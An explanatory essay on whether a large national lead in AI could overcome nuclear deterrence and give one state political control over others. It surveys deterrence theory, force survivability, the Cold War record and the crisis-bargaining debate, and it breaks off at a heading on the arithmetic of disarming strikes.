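# Nuclear deterrence and the political limits of a lead in AI

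## What is the claim, and what must a reader know about nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear deterrence means discouraging an opponent from taking an action by threatening nuclear retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on it for most of the Cold War and did not go to war with each other. It still limits what the United States, Russia and China can do to one another. Strategists now disagree about whether it would continue to do so if one state gained a large lead in artificial intelligence. Some expect the state with the most advanced AI to be able to impose its will on every other state. Others argue that a rival able to retaliate with nuclear weapons could still refuse that state's demands, however far behind it falls in technology.

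The idea of ruling through AI is older than today's systems. In September 2017, Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". The think tank CNAS, in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), took the remark as a sign that this belief was spreading well beyond Russia.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) state the claim more precisely in *Superintelligence Strategy*. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.) They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and they divide the military advantage it might bring into two tiers. Under "subnuclear dominance", a state can project power widely and subdue adversaries, but its rivals' nuclear deterrents still work.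 Their examples are a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, next-generation drones, and exotic devices that wreck electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. A "strategic monopoly" would upend the nuclear balance itself, and its holder could decide its rivals' fate. Examples include sensors that make the ocean "transparent" and so expose submarines, AI that pinpoints every mobile missile launcher, and a missile shield good enough to stop a rival from striking back.

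The two tiers are easy to confuse. A state with subnuclear dominance might be able to win every conventional war it chose to fight and black out a rival's cities, yet still not dare to march on that rival's capital. Only the monopoly amounts to a decisive strategic advantage, the usual term for a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all others. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI might make such an advantage possible, but they do not predict that anyone will gain it. They also think the prospect alone could push rivals to sabotage an AI project while they still can.

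Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, who worked on technology and national security at the White House, replied in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), they argue that the economic and military gains from AI will not let one nuclear power fully impose its preferences on another as long as nuclear deterrents stay in place. They repeated the argument at length in an interview that the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours published in March 2026. Their position, in a phrase from that interview, is that "technological supremacy isn't political supremacy."

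The two camps agree on more than this suggests. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that if AI did undermine deterrence, the leading state would have an unrivalled ability to threaten and coerce. Hendrycks and colleagues implicitly accept, by including a subnuclear tier, that a state can be far superior to its rivals without undermining deterrence. They disagree mostly about how likely AI is to remove a rival's ability to retaliate, and otherwise about how much political control would follow if it did.

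### How deterrence works

A state deters an opponent by convincing it that acting isn't worth it, either because the goal looks too hard or uncertain to achieve, or because the punishment would outweigh the gain. Nuclear weapons make the punishment enormous. The strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1946 that the military's chief purpose had been to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." Iskander Rehman cites the line in *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, a Modern War Institute essay on how superintelligence might affect deterrence.

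To deter a nuclear attack, a state must be able to absorb one and still retaliate with devastating force. Strategists call this a second-strike capability. It depends on the survivability of the state's nuclear force, meaning the likelihood that the force remains usable after an attack. The number of warheads is therefore a poor guide to who can deter whom. If a state keeps a thousand warheads at one airfield, an attacker who can destroy the airfield doesn't have to fear retaliation. A state with fifty warheads in places the attacker can't find is much better protected.

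Mutual assured destruction exists when each of two opponents has a second-strike capability against the other. Neither can gain by striking first, because the other would retaliate and ruin the attacker's country. This is a condition, not a treaty or a policy, and either side may dislike it and look for ways out.

Counterforce is the way out of nuclear deterrence that military planners have studied longest. It means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons and the systems that direct them, rather than its cities. A counterforce attack meant to leave the opponent unable to retaliate at all is called a disarming strike, or, in an older phrase, a "splendid first strike". Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, points out that such a strike could start and end a great-power war within hours, because the defender would then be at the mercy of the attacker's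 remaining weapons. Pimpale thinks a large AI lead could make such a strike possible again.

Nuclear powers still compete under deterrence. In the view Winter-Levy takes from the theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, who prevails depends less on the balance of power (weapons, money, industry) and more on the balance of nerves, meaning which side cares more about the outcome and which will run a higher risk of escalation to get it. A stronger state can still press a nuclear-armed rival on many things, but if it presses on the rival's territory or the survival of its government, the rival's threat of nuclear retaliation is very believable.

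### Where the weapons are

An attacker's task depends on whether the weapons are based on land, at sea or in the air. Land-based missiles sit in underground silos or on mobile launchers, which are large trucks that carry and fire a missile. Silos are hardened against attack, but they can't move, and the opponent knows where they are. Crews can hide a mobile launcher under netting, in a tunnel or beneath a bridge and then drive it somewhere else. Ballistic missile submarines carry long-range nuclear missiles and rely on staying hidden, sometimes for months. Bombers are exposed on the ground, but they can take off on warning of an attack and, unlike missiles, turn back.

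The United States deploys most of its nuclear warheads on submarines. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) counts about 970 deployed warheads on submarines, 400 on land-based missiles and 300 at bomber bases, plus roughly 100 tactical bombs in Europe. The land-based missiles are all in silos. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that American governments judged mobile launchers politically impossible because people would be so alarmed to see nuclear missiles driving past.

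Russia, by contrast, keeps most of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles and also has 12 ballistic missile submarines and 58 strategic bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. *Russian nuclear forces, 2026*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, lists 327 land-based launchers, of which 198 are mobile.

China's force is changing fastest. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that by January 2025 the country had finished, or nearly finished, around 350 new silos for intercontinental missiles. Silos are easier to hit than trucks, but they can still help the force survive an attack. Nobody outside China knows how many it will load, and an attacker who can't tell the full silos from the empty ones has to aim at all of them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* reports that a Chinese submarine fired a JL-2 missile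 more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific in July 2026. From waters near China, that range covers Alaska and Hawaii but not the continental United States. The Pentagon believes that China has already replaced the JL-2s on its submarines with the longer-range JL-3, which would let crews threaten more of the United States from waters where China can protect the submarines. The Bulletin also estimates that China has about 28 launchers for the DF-41, a long-range missile that can be moved by road.

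Britain has only submarines.

These differences mean that a single breakthrough would affect some states more than others, and that a state could lead in AI and still have reason to fear one of the things AI might do. A navy that could track every submarine in the ocean could threaten Britain's whole deterrent and more than half of America's deployed warheads. Russia would still have most of its strategic warheads on land. Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue in *Foreign Affairs* that oceans in which submarines can be easily detected should worry the United States in particular, because it keeps a much higher share of its warheads at sea than Russia or China does.

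### Three routes to removing retaliation

Lalwani outlined for 80,000 Hours three ways a state could take away a rival's second strike. It could destroy the rival's weapons in a disarming strike, which would require locating every silo, submarine and mobile launcher. It could stop launch orders by disabling the rival's nuclear command and control, which consists of the sensors, command posts, communications and procedures that leaders use to detect attacks and order launches. Or it could build missile defences that could intercept whatever the rival fired back.

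An attacker could also combine these capabilities, which is more worrying than any one of them alone. Winter-Levy suggests that a cyberattack on command and control might be most useful for delaying the rival's response, which would give the attacker longer to hunt for submarines and trucks. Lalwani said that American interceptors would probably stop a single intercontinental missile, but that their success rate would drop sharply against a barrage. Missile defences that could not stop a full arsenal might therefore do better against the few missiles that survived a first strike.

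AI can also help the side that is hiding its weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues list among their possible superweapons a "fog of war machine", meaning AI that generates elaborate deceptions. They count it as a threat to deterrence because it could confuse a state about what is happening to it. They take the phrase from the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who reaches the opposite conclusion. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises his argument that better deception would make the attacker's picture of the battlefield less accurate and counterforce less reliable, and so help deterrence to hold. Both effects seem possible at once, but general confusion ought to hurt the attacker more, because planning a disarming strike requires an almost complete picture and keeping a few missiles hidden does not.

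### From an AI lead to political control

Put together, the claim that a lead in AI would bring control over other nuclear powers is a chain with four links:

1. The lead becomes military capability.
2. That capability removes the rival's ability to retaliate.
3. The leading state's leaders are willing to use the capability, or to threaten to.
4. The rival complies.

The argument can fail at any of them.

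Turning a lead in AI into military capability takes more than the best model. For *AI and International Security* (2026), a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior American national security figures, many of whom thought adoption would be the deciding factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared an armed force that can't absorb AI to a person at a feast with a wired jaw. Rehman makes the same case from history, pointing out that electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread through the societies that invented them. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that such comparisons fit superintelligence poorly, because it would speed up all later military innovation.

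Pruet and colleagues use a thought experiment to illustrate what that speed-up could mean for removing an enemy's ability to retaliate. They suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster, so that by 2040 the field has made a century of progress at the old rate. When the last of the twelve Columbia-class submarines that the United States is building went on its first deployment, the science would already be fifty years past the point the submarine's planners expected at the end of its life. The factor of ten is an assumption, but the example shows why nobody should rest the case for deterrence on what sensors can do now.

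A state that is able to attack may still be unwilling to. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might doubt it, since no one could have tested the system against the real target, and acting on it would mean firing hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons. A threat would be a less drastic step than an attack, but it would give the rival time to move its weapons or use them.

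Writers on AI discuss compliance less than any other link in the argument. A government that has lost its nuclear weapons still has a population, an army and a territory that somebody would have to run. Winter-Levy points to Vietnam and Afghanistan as places where overwhelming American technology did not produce obedience.

The claim is true only if all four links hold, so its probability is the product of the four, each judged on the assumption that the earlier ones have held. Someone who gives each link a four-in-five chance should give the whole chain about two in five (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41), though these figures are only an illustration. A state that could locate every submarine on Earth would have extraordinary AI, which might also help it rehearse the attack, reassure its own generals and frighten the other side. Anyone who accepts the second link should therefore probably raise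 their estimates for the third and fourth, rather than judge them by picturing today's leaders with today's tools.

### Goldstein and Salib's dilemma

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI), in OpenAI's words, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable tasks. They argue that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world. If AGI breaks deterrence, they argue, everyone will be in greater danger, whoever wins.

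Even if nuclear deterrence holds, the state that wins the AI race still gains a lot. Nuclear threats are believable only where the stakes are high enough to risk a nuclear reply, and American weapons did not keep Russia out of Ukraine. A state with AGI could therefore expect to do very well in proxy wars, and might start more of them. Goldstein and Salib doubt that a United States that had lost the race could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. It could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the globe. For a small country that depends on a distant protector, this subnuclear dominance might be hard to tell apart from dominance that overcomes nuclear deterrence.

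A state that had disarmed all its rivals might well feel safer than before, and Goldstein and Salib describe it demanding tribute or annexing large parts of the world. The danger to everyone comes mostly before that point. A government that expected to lose its deterrent could hand launch authority to more people, in case an attack killed the president. It could build a "dead hand", a system that launches automatically unless someone keeps cancelling it. It could also hide a stockpile in a remote place and threaten to set it off there, since enough explosions anywhere might cause a nuclear winter and no missile defence would help. Each of these steps raises the chance of an accidental or unauthorised launch, and fear alone might lead a government to take any of them before any AI had found a submarine.

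## What has superior power won against nuclear-armed or determined opponents?

Strong states have often failed to get their way with weak ones, whether or not nuclear weapons were involved. People debating AI often cite this history, but some of their favourite examples show something different from what they claim.

An AI leader that wanted to impose its will would need what Thomas Schelling called compellence, a threat that makes an opponent do something, such as give up territory or end a weapons programme. Deterrence only requires the opponent not to act. In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, Preble and Ruiz (2026) argue that advocates of a larger American arsenal repeatedly confuse the two, and so assume that weapons that can prevent an attack can also extract concessions.

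### Resolve

The balance of nerves that Schelling and Jervis described, usually called the balance of resolve, follows from mutual assured destruction. In an ordinary war, a state can make up for caring less about the outcome by being stronger, but it cannot do so when neither side can win.

Jervis added that the balance of resolve usually favours the side defending the status quo, because people fight harder to keep what they have than to gain something they have been living without. Defenders had this advantage before 1945 too, but mutual vulnerability increases it because the challenger can't offset it with a bigger army.

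Avey (2023) argues in *Just Like Yesterday?* that if defenders have such a clear advantage, it is unclear why they would ever need to take risks, or why a challenger's risk-taking would work. Part of the answer must be that governments disagree about which of them is the defender. Beijing and Washington, for example, each claim to be protecting the status quo over Taiwan.

### How a brinkmanship crisis works

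A state cannot credibly threaten to start a war that would destroy it. Schelling's solution was for the state to create a risk of war instead. It takes a step, such as putting bombers in the air or sending ships into contested water, after which war might start without anyone deciding to start it. The political scientist Robert Powell built formal models of this in the late 1980s, and their core can be written in one line of algebra.

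Suppose a government values the thing in dispute at V and would lose D in a nuclear war. If it backs down, it gets nothing. If it holds firm, there is a chance p that events run out of control, and otherwise the opponent gives in. Holding firm is then worth (1 − p)V − pD, which beats backing down as long as

p < V / (V + D).

That limit, the largest risk of disaster a state will accept, is what Powell means by resolve. Say a nuclear war would cost each side 1,000, and an island is worth 10 to the challenger and 30 to the defender. The challenger will accept a risk of about 1 percent and the defender about 3 percent. (The numbers are invented. Only each state's own ratio of stake to disaster matters.)

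If both governments knew these figures there would be no crisis, because the challenger would see that it was going to lose and would not start one. Crises happen because neither side knows the other's limit. The challenger makes a move, the defender responds with a step that raises the risk a little, and the challenger must then quit or raise the risk further. Each step also reveals something about the limits, since a government still in the contest at 2 percent must have a limit above 2 percent. The contest ends when one side quits or the disaster happens. In Powell's models the more resolute side doesn't always win, because it may overestimate its opponent's resolve and quit first.

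The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 followed this pattern fairly closely. The Soviet Union secretly began installing missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy demanded their removal, put a naval blockade around the island and moved American forces to their second-highest state of alert. Some of the risk that followed was outside either leader's control. On 27 October a Soviet air-defence crew shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow. The same day, American ships were forcing a Soviet submarine to the surface, and its captain reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo until a fellow officer talked him out of it. The next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to take American missiles out of Turkey.

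Superior strength could still matter in this formula if it reduces D. Kroenig (2013) proposes in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* that a state with a larger arsenal expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can run a higher risk of one. In the example, a challenger that cut its expected loss from 1,000 to 300 would raise its limit to 3.2 percent and outlast the defender.

The idea is sound, but the size of the effect depends on how far D actually falls. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Kroenig's later book, Charles Glaser objected that counting warheads, ruined cities and deaths does not overturn the older case against superiority under mutual assured destruction. A government that expects to lose its fifty largest cities is unlikely to be emboldened because its enemy would lose eighty.

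A rival will accept more risk when an AI leader demands more of it. If the leader asks the rival to surrender its independence, which the rival values at 500, the rival will accept a risk of 33 percent. A leader whose own stake is 10 could match that only by cutting its expected loss from 1,000 to 20. On these numbers, the leader needs a 98 percent reduction to win a country, compared with 70 percent to win an island.

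### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States had the world's only atomic bombs for four years after August 1945. This is the closest historical case to the "strategic monopoly" that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, and the United States gained very little from it.

US Secretary of State James Byrnes went to a foreign ministers' meeting in London in September 1945 expecting the bomb to make the Soviet Union easier to deal with over Eastern Europe. Soviet foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov joked about the bomb in Byrnes's pocket and conceded nothing. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed atomic energy under an international authority with inspection powers. The Soviet Union rejected it and kept building its own bomb. Communists consolidated their hold on Poland and Hungary, and took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948. When Stalin blockaded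 West Berlin that June, President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but they weren't equipped to carry atomic bombs, and an airlift kept the city supplied.

Soviet troops left northern Iran in May 1946. Truman later credited an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. By the time the troops left, Moscow had extracted the promise of an oil concession from Tehran.

The United States rarely attached a nuclear threat to a demand during its nuclear monopoly. In *Compelling with the Bomb?*, Downes and Glaser (2024) looked for every case since 1945 in which a state did so and found none between the surrender of Japan and 1956 (they class the Berlin blockade as deterrence). Merely having the bomb therefore did not make the Soviet Union obedient, but we can't tell from this period what an explicit ultimatum would have achieved.

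The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. Several American officers favoured simply attacking before the Soviet Union had a bomb, and the idea persisted after it got one. In 1950 the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, after he told a reporter that he could break up Russia's "A-bomb nests" in a week if ordered to.

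Truman had good practical reasons not to strike. The United States had 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and about 50 in 1948, and in the early years it kept none assembled. A team of several dozen specialists needed around two days to put one together. In 1948 the Air Force had only about thirty bombers that could drop them. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon studied the war plan, which by then called for dropping 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but not to force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

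American leaders also had moral objections to using the bomb. Truman told his advisers in July 1948 that it was not a military weapon, because it wiped out women, children and unarmed people. NSC 68, the strategy paper that officials wrote for him in April 1950, warned that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant and that it wouldn't make the Kremlin capitulate. Since moral objections and doubts about effectiveness both weighed against an attack, it is hard to tell which explains American restraint.

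Eisenhower's first years in office help a little to show whether the United States held back from attacking the Soviet Union because it had too few warheads or because of conscience. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand warheads and the Soviet Union perhaps a tenth as many, so the stockpile was no longer the obstacle. In a memo that September, Eisenhower wondered whether duty to future generations required starting a war at the best moment, but official policy ruled this out the following year. That isn't clear evidence of conscience, because fear of retaliation had partly replaced the shortage of warheads as a reason for restraint. Truman's bombing of two cities in 1945 also counts against conscience as the explanation. Eisenhower raised a further problem that more warheads could not solve when he asked a group of officers in 1954 what anybody was supposed to do with a ruined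 country stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok.

A state that used AI to disarm its rivals would already have plenty of warheads, so Truman's shortage of them is a poor guide to what it would do, but Eisenhower's question would still apply.

### Does nuclear superiority win crises?

Political scientists have tried to answer this question by counting cases, but two studies published in *International Organization* in January 2013 seem to contradict each other.

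Kroenig studied 20 crises between 1950 and 2001 in which both sides had nuclear weapons, drawn from the established International Crisis Behavior dataset. He counted a state as a winner if it achieved its basic goals, and as superior if it had more warheads than its opponent. Superior states won 53 percent of the time and inferior ones 15 percent. The figures don't add up to 100 because in many crises nobody won.

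In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) used Sechser's dataset of more than 200 compellent threats (demands to change the status quo, backed by a threat of force) to test whether nuclear-armed states succeed more often when they make them. Nuclear states succeeded 20 percent of the time, and other states more than 30 percent. Sechser and Fuhrmann think nuclear threats are hard to believe because the weapons are poor tools for seizing territory and because a state that used them to gain something would face sanctions, isolation and perhaps armed intervention.

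Kroenig then debated Sechser and Fuhrmann on the blog *Duck of Minerva* in March 2013. In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part II* (2013), Sechser and Fuhrmann pointed out that the superior side had won only 10 of Kroenig's 20 crises and compared the result to a coin flip. That comparison is misleading because their own table shows that 8 of the other 10 crises had no winner. The inferior side won only two, the Berlin Wall crisis of 1961 and the war in Angola, so the superior side won 10 of the 12 crises that had a winner.

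Sechser and Fuhrmann raised more serious objections in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III* (2013). Kroenig had turned 20 crises into 52 observations by splitting them into pairs of states and entering each pair twice, once as a victory and once as a defeat. They compared this to an exit poll that lists every voter twice. They also objected that his measure of the nuclear balance ignored alliances. In 1961 the Soviet Union got its way over Berlin against an American-led alliance with far more warheads. Kroenig compared the Soviet arsenal with those of Britain and France separately, so one defeat for the superior side became four observations in favour of superiority. When Sechser and Fuhrmann allowed for alliances, the apparent effect of superiority disappeared.

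Kroenig replied in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV* (2013) that scholars of crises normally count participants, since both sides can win or both can lose. Counting crises instead gives a similar result, with the superior state achieving its goals in 55 percent of them and the inferior state in 20 percent. He thought it absurd to pool allied arsenals in a case like Suez in 1956, when Washington was pressing Britain and France to withdraw, and said his result held when he excluded every state with a nuclear-armed protector. Pooling allied arsenals and counting them separately are each wrong for some crises, because the United States backed Britain in Berlin but not at Suez.

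They also disagreed about which cases to include. Kroenig counts the Congo in 1964 as an American victory because American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages from Soviet-backed rebels, though Washington demanded nothing of Moscow and got no concession from it. He also counts the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, which his critics regard as at most a case of deterrence. Kroenig answered that the line between deterrence and compellence is often blurred. For example, whether Kennedy was defending the status quo in Cuba depends on whether the status quo is the situation before or after the missiles arrived.

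Kroenig (2013) had his own objections to the other dataset. He noted that almost nothing in it predicted success except a show of force during the crisis, and that in some of the models in the appendix, states weaker in both nuclear and conventional arms were more likely to succeed. He took this as a sign of faulty data. His critics answered that weak states have good reasons to resist strong ones, such as building a reputation. As Kroenig said, that doesn't explain why weak states should be better than strong ones at making threats.

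Later work mostly disagrees with Kroenig. Higgins et al., in *Survivability Not Superiority*, found that his result did not hold under reasonable changes to the coding and the statistical model, and that victory was instead associated with an assured second-strike capability. Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, argues that warhead counts leave out much of a state's nuclear capability, and that American and Soviet leaders interpreted the same balance inconsistently. According to *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority Brinkmanship Theory*, Logan also reran Kroenig's models and found no significant effect of superiority on crisis outcomes. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) suggests that conflicting results should be expected, because crises follow different logics and small choices about which ones to include can change the answer.

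Twenty crises are probably too few to settle whether nuclear superiority helps states win. The United States was a winner in seven of the ten crises that the superior side won, and it also had the larger navy, the richer economy and more allies. No regression on so few cases can reliably show which of these advantages mattered. Even if Kroenig is entirely right, no nuclear power took over the government of another in any of these crises. The gains on his list include a hostage rescue and Moscow giving up a submarine base in Cuba.

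### The threats that demanded something

Neither dataset contains many nuclear threats. Downes and Glaser found a nuclear threat in only 6 of the 50 compellent threats by nuclear states in Sechser's data, and in about 17 percent of Kroenig's cases. Their own list of nuclear threats is also short.

| Who threatened whom | Year | Demand | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Japan | 1945 | Surrender | Yes |
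| Soviet Union, Britain and France | 1956 | Leave the Suez Canal | No (they left for other reasons) |
| Soviet Union, Western powers | 1958 | Leave West Berlin | No |
| Soviet Union, Western powers | 1961 | Leave West Berlin | No |
| United States, Soviet Union | 1962 | Remove missiles from Cuba | Yes |
| Soviet Union, China | June 1969 | Resume border talks | No |
| Soviet Union, China | August 1969 | Resume border talks | Yes |
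| United States, Soviet Union and North Vietnam | 1969 | End the Vietnam War | No |
| United States, Egypt | 1973 | Drop a request for superpower troops | No (Egypt complied for other reasons) |
| India, Pakistan | 2001–02 | Stop backing militants | No |

Downes and Glaser warn against reading the poor record of three successes in ten as a measure of how useful power is. Governments usually know how strong an opponent is before they start a dispute, and those that expect to lose stay out or give way early. By the time someone makes a nuclear threat, the governments still in the crisis tend to be well matched in strength and commitment. The record therefore misses the earlier effect of strength on which governments entered the crisis and stayed in it. The same process might explain why powerful states do so badly in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, although Kroenig says their own checks ruled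 this out.

If so, an AI leader might win some concessions without ever issuing a threat. Downes and Glaser doubted that this happens with nuclear weapons, since large concessions would be visible and a target would do better to wait for the threat before giving way. Their argument seems right for territory but is weaker for the terms of a trade deal or a vote at the United Nations, where outsiders would not notice that a government had chosen not to resist.

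Superior weapons should count for more when they come as a surprise. Japan didn't know the American bomb existed, so it couldn't take it into account. After Hiroshima, Truman threatened further attacks. The United States bombed Nagasaki three days later, hours after the Soviet Union entered the war, and within a week Japan announced its surrender. American forces occupied the country until 1952 and wrote it a new constitution.

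American control of occupied Japan was about as complete as political control gets, and it depended on more than the bomb. The United States had already blockaded Japan and burned most of its large cities, and historians still argue about how much the bombs contributed to its surrender. Japan's own leaders had told people to cooperate, and General Douglas MacArthur kept the emperor and governed through Japanese ministries. Most importantly, Japan could not do comparable damage to an American city.

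The Soviet Union used tanks to crush the Hungarian uprising of 1956 and installed a government that lasted until the late 1980s. Hungary had no nuclear weapons, no other country was willing to fight for it, and Soviet troops stayed.

An AI capability kept secret until the middle of a crisis would have some of the coercive effect of the Hiroshima bombing, because the rival would have chosen to fight without accounting for it. However, the United States could prove it had the bomb by using one and still threaten to use another, while a state that proved it could find submarines or get into a rival's networks would show the rival which weaknesses to fix.

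### Russia, North Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan

Winter-Levy gave 80,000 Hours the example of Russia, whose economy is about a fifteenth the size of America's and whose conventional forces are far weaker. The United States still has limited leverage over Russia on the issues it cares about most. In Ukraine, the United States sent weapons and intelligence but kept its own troops out of the fighting. Russia's leverage was limited too. Vladimir Putin warned in February 2022 that anyone who interfered would face consequences never seen in their history, but the weapons still arrived. Each side's nuclear arsenal kept the other from escalating all the way, but didn't force it to comply.

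Russia is also a rough test of what near-supremacy in nuclear arms is worth. As Preble and Ruiz recount, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2006 that the United States had achieved nuclear primacy, or was on the verge of it. If they were right, it is hard to find anything Washington gained from it, and Russia still invaded Georgia in 2008.

North Korea is among the poorest states in Asia, and it has kept its nuclear weapons through two decades of United Nations sanctions. But it defied the United States long before it had a bomb, so nuclear weapons only partly explain its ability to resist. In 1968 it seized the American spy ship *Pueblo* and held the crew for eleven months, until the United States signed an apology. Artillery within range of Seoul and an alliance with China protected it then and still do. The bomb has made attacking North Korea more dangerous,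 but an attack was already unwise without it.

The Vietnamese communists and the Taliban had no nuclear weapons, so their victories are weak evidence about nuclear deterrence. Vietnam is slightly relevant because one reason the United States never invaded the North was fear of war with China, which tested its first bomb in 1964. In Afghanistan, the Americans and their local allies removed the Taliban government in about two months. Over the next twenty years they failed to build a government that could survive without American support, and the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021. The United States could destroy any target it could find, but it could not get enough Afghans to obey the government it preferred through any effort that American voters would keep supporting.

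Resistance to occupation and nuclear retaliation are different limits on power, and AI could weaken one without affecting the other. Someone who expects AI to make policing and surveillance very cheap can accept all the evidence from Vietnam and Afghanistan and still think a country leading in AI could govern one it had conquered. But cheap policing would not help against a rival that could destroy the leader's cities with nuclear weapons before the occupation began.

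### Getting one's way below the nuclear threshold

A country that leads in AI might not need to conquer anybody. The strategist Glenn Snyder suggested in 1965 that when both sides feel sure neither will start a nuclear war, they may feel freer to fight a smaller one, an idea known as the stability-instability paradox. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and within a year Pakistani soldiers had occupied mountain positions near the town of Kargil, on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. India drove them off with artillery and air strikes and took care not to cross the line.

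Scholars disagree about whether Kargil fits the theory. Paul Kapur argues nearly the reverse, that Pakistan attacked because the situation was unstable, hoping that fear of nuclear war would restrain India and bring in outside mediators. On either reading, nuclear weapons allowed a war but limited how far India would take it, and Pakistan gained nothing by starting it.

In a later model by Powell, from 2015, the more conventional force the stronger side uses in such a war, the more likely it is to win if the war stays limited, but the more likely the war is to escalate out of control. A state whose lead in AI gave it much better drones and missiles would benefit if it could win quickly with small forces, but it would be in a worse position if those weapons threatened to make the enemy's army collapse, because a losing government might then use its nuclear weapons.

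Economic pressure has forced a nuclear power to back down at least once. Britain had been a nuclear power for four years when it landed troops at Suez in 1956. The Eisenhower administration refused to support the pound or to let Britain borrow from the International Monetary Fund until it agreed to withdraw, and Britain gave way within weeks. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare-earth metals, and in the truce that followed the United States lowered some tariffs and suspended a new export-control rule. Sanctions on Russia had a much more ambitious aim and failed to end the war in Ukraine, which was still going on at the end of 2025. Much of the difference lies in what was at stake, since Britain could do without the canal.

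An AI leader would be in a strong position in this kind of bargaining. If other economies came to depend on its models, it could threaten to cut them off, and the threat would be credible because carrying it out would kill few people. It could probably get better terms on trade, technical standards and disputes that its rivals regard as secondary. The more often it used this power, the more its rivals would spend on building their own systems.

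Cyber operations work poorly as threats because a government that names the power grid it can switch off gives the other side a chance to fix the vulnerability. States therefore tend to use such access for sabotage instead of bargaining. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli computer worm discovered in 2010, wrecked roughly a thousand centrifuges and slowed Iran's uranium enrichment, but Iran replaced them and later enriched far more. A larger attack might cross the threshold for nuclear retaliation, which the victim decides. Russia's published doctrine allows for nuclear retaliation against an attack on sites that its nuclear forces need in order to respond, and a blackout across half the country could easily affect some of those sites.

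A stronger power can also use "salami tactics", taking what it wants in small steps. Schelling's example is a child who, told to stay out of the water, sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little deeper. The brinkmanship formula shows why this is hard to resist. A rival that values its independence at 500 will risk a one-in-three chance of nuclear war to keep it. If the stronger power takes that independence in a hundred slices worth 5 each, the rival should accept a risk of only half a percent over any one of them.

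The rival can defend itself by treating each slice as a sign of what is coming and fighting over the principle. Governments sometimes manage this, as when the Western powers held on to West Berlin, which had almost no military value, because they thought giving it up would lead to worse. But China built islands in the South China Sea from 2013 onward, and no one used force to stop it.

Ukraine showed in 2025 that limited attacks on a nuclear-armed state can extend to parts of its nuclear force. On 1 June its security service launched 117 drones from trucks smuggled deep into Russia and hit bombers at several airfields. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft. American officials thought the number was closer to 20, about half of them beyond repair. Some of the aircraft were strategic bombers that Russia counts as part of its nuclear deterrent. Russia responded with conventional missiles and drones.

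Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, attacked the nuclear forces of Russia, which has the world's largest arsenal, and suffered no nuclear reply. This casts doubt on the idea that nuclear deterrence protects the weapons themselves from attack. However, Ukraine was fighting for its existence and had unusually little left to fear. The raid also left Russia's missiles and submarines untouched and won no political concession from Moscow.

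An AI leader could try the same thing on a larger scale, disabling a few bombers one year and a few mobile launchers the next, and denying responsibility when it could. Each raid might look too small to justify nuclear war. But the rival would have to judge every time whether it was facing another limited raid or the start of a disarming strike. Each raid would also leave it with fewer weapons and a stronger reason to use them early.

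## How certain would a disarming strike have to be?

A disarming strike leaves less room for error than a battle, which an army can win while missing many of its targets. The rival will fire back with any weapons the strike misses. How close to perfect the strike must be depends partly on arithmetic and partly on how much damage the attacker thinks a few surviving weapons would do to it.

### The arithmetic

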